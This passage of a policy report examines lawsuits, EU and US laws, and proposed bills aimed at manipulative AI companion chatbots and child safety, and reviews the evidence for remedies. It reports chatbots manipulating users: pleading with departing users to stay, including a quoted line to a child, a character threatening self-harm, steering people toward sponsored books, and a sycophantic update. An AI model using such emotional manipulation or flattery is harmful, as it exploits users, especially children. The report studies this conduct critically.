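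The jury then has to judge what would have happened otherwise. The relevant comparison may be with a safer chatbot that ended the conversation or alerted a parent, rather than with no chatbot at all. Nobody can run that experiment, and statistics can't settle the question either. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide whatever it does, so a long list of deaths doesn't show that it raises the risk. Even if its average effect were zero, it could still have harmed a particular teenager.

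### What a deception claim has to prove

A state can avoid much of this difficulty by suing under consumer protection law. The table compares the main types of claim. Its three Florida rows use the legal tests in Florida's complaint.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death (Garcia, Raine) | The company's wrongful conduct was a cause of the death | The death |
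| Negligence (Florida) | The company was careless, and this caused damage | The damage |
| Unfair practice (Florida) | Consumers couldn't reasonably avoid an injury that outweighs the benefits | Substantial injury to consumers |
| Deceptive practice (Florida) | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Some detriment to the consumer |
| Deceptive practice (Texas, as the state reads its law) | The company did something deceptive | None |

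Florida could win its deception claim by proving that OpenAI misled parents about its safeguards, even if it never proved that ChatGPT caused a death. Similarly, a state can sue a shop for advertising untested headphones as safe for children's ears without finding a child whose hearing they damaged, because parents who relied on the advertisement paid for a safety that the shop couldn't promise. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that Texas goes further, claiming the power to pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm.

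Both states' laws allow penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. In Florida, a company can be penalized even if it did not know its conduct was deceptive or unfair, as long as it should have known.

The states still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, which may be hard when the wording is vague. A promise to "help" keep teenagers safe does not guarantee their safety, and courts often treat general boasts as sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally. A specific claim, such as when parents receive an alert, would be easier to test.

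Florida also makes the more ambitious claim that ChatGPT deceives people whenever it uses "I" and emotional language to suggest that it has human characteristics. A court may doubt that this would mislead adults, most of whom know that ChatGPT is a machine. The claim may be stronger for children, because the FTC, whose interpretations carry weight under Florida's law, judges a practice aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand it. Under that test, the research on children who know a chatbot is software but still ask whether it feels happy could become evidence.

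The claim about "I" is also more vulnerable to a free-speech defence. OpenAI would have trouble using that defence for a false statement to parents about safety, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. If a state sues over what the chatbot itself tells a teenager, the court has to address the question Judge Conway left open.

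## Laws against manipulative chatbots in the European Union and the United States

The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT mostly apply older laws to chatbots after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have also begun to write rules that define in advance how a company's chatbot may treat its users.

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note for the European Parliament's research service. Its closest provision is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has banned some AI practices since February 2025.

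### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The table shows what an authority has to prove under each.

| | Manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation |
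| Influence | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect |
| Decision | The person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have | No separate requirement |
| Harm | It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

The word "purposefully" could let a company escape the first ban. De Freitas's team couldn't tell whether anyone had planned the manipulative goodbyes on companion apps, and a regulator might not be able to either. The second ban doesn't include that word and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* points out, it covers "the objective, or the effect", so it can apply to behaviour the provider never intended. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 also make providers responsible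 for not releasing systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a banned way.

Both bans require significant harm, so they do not cover most of the manipulation that researchers have measured. For example, the chatbots that promoted sponsored books bypassed people's judgement on a large scale, but buying a $7 novel does not cause significant harm.

### A companion app that pleads with a 13-year-old

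Suppose a 13-year-old in Lyon tells her AI companion at 11 p.m. that she is going to bed. It replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?", and she keeps chatting for another half hour. The reply is taken from the audit of how AI companions respond to goodbyes.

The second ban covers her because of her age. *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, by 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, reports that under the guidelines the ban protects everyone under 18. The guidelines also single out chatbots as particularly harmful to children because they can foster emotional dependency. Under the guidelines, a risk may be tolerable for adults but unacceptable for children, so the company would have a weak defence if it argued that it sends adults the same line and therefore isn't exploiting anyone's age.

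The authority must then show that the plea materially distorted her behaviour. She did stay, but the only experiment on this tactic tested adults, who stayed for less than a minute on average.

Significant harm is the hardest part to show. Half an hour of lost sleep doesn't qualify, but under the guidelines harm can accumulate, so the authority could point to months of such nights, falling marks and friends she no longer sees. It would then have to separate the app's contribution from everything else in her life, as the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI had to, though its task is somewhat easier because it only has to show that harm is reasonably likely.

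Pleading once with a user to stay is therefore probably legal, but pleading for months with a child who is visibly losing sleep may not be. Even a single threat by a character to kill itself if the user leaves would make a stronger case for a violation. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman who had received such a threat. These conclusions are an interpretation of the law's text and of guidelines that don't bind the courts.

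If Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't apply, the Act offers users little other protection. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's role in teen AI safety*, many chatbots only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, which doesn't help a child who already knows this. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The Digital Services Act does more for minors, because its Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, describes more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do so. But the Digital Services Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, so it may not cover a private chat with a companion chatbot.

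### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed two further laws in autumn 2026. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject them.

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through it article by article. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar ban already in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

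An annex would list dark patterns that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out.

Several other provisions bear on chatbots and children:

- Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor.
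- Virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approves them. All five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues tried sold one.
- Games could not offer minors loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents), and users would get an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*.
- The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

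A less prominent clause could matter more for companion apps because it would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). EU consumer law protects people from practices that distort such decisions. A plea that keeps a user in the chat could therefore be an unfair practice even if the user buys nothing, and nobody would have to prove significant harm. It is unclear whether an "interface" includes the sentences a chatbot writes or only the buttons and menus around them.

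Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. In the consultation before it, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, by the Brussels think tank EPC. The gap in existing law for traders that aren't platforms is a good argument against that view.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new bans but objects that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. An off switch, for example, helps only people who notice that a feature is keeping them on a service. She also cites the Commission's estimate that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of their time.

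The blog criticises the article on advertising for leaving out a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) had urged the Commission to use the Act against the incentives that advertising creates for chatbots, because people who confide in ChatGPT would find it hard to detect when they are being steered.

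### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The Commission's other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, addresses chatbots directly. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

Its Article 14 would apply to companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out the main duties:

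- Providers must avoid features that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although small companies would be exempt from the monitoring.
- A social network, video platform or game may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

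Under this change, an authority handling the case of the girl in Lyon would have to show that a companion chatbot that pleads with departing users is likely to make minors emotionally dependent. It would no longer have to show that the company meant to manipulate her or that she came to significant harm.

Roeingh mainly criticizes the proposal for not making clear when attachment becomes dependency. A child may return to the same companion every day and find comfort in it without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training, although training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without anyone designing a "friend".

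The proposed KIDS Act also sets age limits. Children under 13 could not open social media accounts at all (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), and under-15s could not open them on their own on certain social networks and video platforms (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Parliament had gone further in a 2025 resolution, when it asked for a default minimum age of 16 for AI companions too, with access from 13 if a parent gave permission (Digital Fairness Act newsletter, *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*). The European Parliament (2025) also states that minors are more vulnerable to chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. This is a reasonable inference, but Parliament presents it as an established fact.

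### California and New York

New York passed the first American law specifically about chatbots as part of its 2025 budget. JCOTS reports that the law requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

California passed SB 243 later that year, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to keep the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot may not produce sexually explicit material, must disclose that it isn't human and must suggest a break every three hours.

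SB 243 would do little to stop companion chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye. It doesn't forbid a chatbot to plead with a user to stay, and a child who tries to leave after 20 minutes won't see the reminder that appears after three hours. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers changed the bill at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games. Some analysts cited by JCOTS think the exemptions may even cover mainstream chatbot providers.

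On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws to protect children from the risks of social media and chatbots (Austin, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*). The measures include limits on chatbot sessions, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). These limits are stricter than reminders, which a child can dismiss.

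### Other states and Congress

State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Ten have specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety, which helps explain why many states focused on children.

Many of the bills follow SB 243. JCOTS finds that most share the same basic duties:

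| Type of duty | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users at regular intervals that the chatbot isn't human |
| Crisis response | Detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help |
| Honesty about qualifications | Stop the chatbot from posing as a licensed medical professional |
| Protection of minors | Limit sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design |
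| Reporting | Publish or file regular reports on safety and incidents |

State attorneys general usually enforce these laws. The limits on manipulative design come closest to covering companion chatbots that plead with users, but most of the other duties concern crises or what the chatbot claims to be.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. Four bills were under consideration:

| Bill | Status | Main provisions on chatbots |
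|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Bars minors from AI companions and requires companion users to verify their age |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced | Bans advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Requires disclosures and three-hour break reminders for minors, orders a four-year study of their mental health, and blocks state laws on the same matters |
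| Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act | Passed the House | Requires disclosures, and for minors crisis resources and three-hour break reminders |

The last of these is also called the "KIDS Act" but is unrelated to the European proposal. The SAFE BOTs Act could weaken protection in some states, because its block on state laws might remove rules stricter than its own.

### What supports the remedies

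These laws and bills rely on five kinds of remedy: disclosure, bans on tactics, age limits, testing before release and parental controls. There is little evidence that any of them protects children. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI published since 2019 and recorded whether anyone had proposed, built or evaluated a countermeasure for each risk. For most risks, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured how well the software worked rather than whether it protected children from harm.

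The review covers only computing and security venues, and 71 of its 100 studies come from a single conference, so it may have missed trials in psychology or medicine. It also covers all kinds of AI, including school software and child welfare systems, but its findings fit the research on chatbots. None of the 100 studies followed children over the long term, which researchers would have to do to study dependency.

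Disclosure is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is the most discouraging. Labels barely changed what adults chose or what children wanted, and most teenagers already know that a chatbot isn't human, so a notice gives them no new information. Saha and colleagues recommend varying the amount of detail by age, since long explanations can overwhelm children.

The case for banning manipulative tactics is stronger, though indirect. The research on goodbyes shows that these tactics keep adults talking and that an app can work without them. Nobody has measured whether children sleep better or spend more time with friends once a companion app stops using them. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may push young people to other systems, and describe gentler measures, such as natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people.

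Age limits would prevent harm if they kept children out, but many children already use chatbots meant for people aged 13 and over. Age limits also do not address the reasons young people use companion chatbots. Saha and colleagues point out that young people's dependence often occurs alongside loneliness or low mood, which remain after a ban.

Testing before release can catch a fault before millions of children encounter it. But a test finds only what it measures, as OpenAI learned from its sycophantic update, and a test that lasts a few days can't show the effects of months of conversation. Tests may also be unrealistic if adults or language models play the child. In one study that Saha and colleagues review, software trained on adults posing as minors did poorly at detecting sexual risks in young people's real Instagram messages. Saha and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which even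 the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI.

Parental controls only work if parents know about them and have time to use them. JCOTS recommends making the strictest settings the default for minors, so that parents would have to choose to loosen them. Alerting parents is riskier. In the studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, young people worried that an AI would pass on what they had confided, which could discourage them from seeking help. An automatic message to a parent could also endanger a child who has reported abuse at home.

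JCOTS recommends that lawmakers act, though it acknowledges that the solutions are untested. It argues that social media companies' voluntary promises mostly failed and that the evidence came too late, partly because the companies kept their data to themselves. Mandatory incident reports would at least help to supply the missing data, and JCOTS wants lawmakers to review the results after a year.

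### Objections and replies

In the United States, free speech may be the most serious obstacle to these laws. The First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as the right to speak, so a user could claim a right to read what a chatbot would have written. JCOTS thinks it is too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. It proposes regulating design features rather than content. This works for memory settings and session limits, but less well for a ban on pleading, which restricts what a chatbot says. Session limits are easier to defend in court, but they can also cut off a teenager who is revising for an exam.

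Age checks reduce privacy. A company that has to treat minors differently must find out which users are minors, and JCOTS warns that some bills could lead companies to collect more data about children. The Digital Fairness Act avoids this by not requiring traders to process extra data to work out a user's age. But a company that never checks ages may never be "reasonably certain" that a user is 12. JCOTS suggests giving everyone a default chatbot with little flattery and no imitated feelings, and requiring an account for anything more intimate. Adults would lose very little, and the company would need to know much less about its users.

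Some rules would also take away things that help young people. Roeingh gives the example of a child who tells a companion about suicidal thoughts one evening. If the companion has no record of this the next day, it may miss the danger. The KIDS Act's safety exception is meant to prevent that, but a company would presumably have to keep and search old conversations to find the ones that matter. This would undo some of the gain in privacy. Supporters can reply that Article 14 restricts certain features and leaves companionship itself legal. Goutbeek's review supports that approach, since she found that both the harms and the benefits of companions depend heavily on how companies design them.

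Finally, companies can't reliably obey rules if the wording is unclear. Critics of the American laws complain that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "technically feasible" are vague. Most states have no specialist agency to explain them, and attorneys general have limited staff and many other consumer cases. The phrase "emotional dependencies" in the KIDS Act is at least as vague.

Narrower rules would help because inspectors could check whether companies follow them. For example, a rule could ban chatbots from pressuring a child who has said goodbye. An inspector could test a chatbot by sending it a few hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas's team did, and people can fairly easily agree on which replies are manipulative. Companies could obey such a rule and switch to a tactic that isn't banned, which is a good reason to let regulators add to the list of banned tactics, as the Digital Fairness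 Act would.
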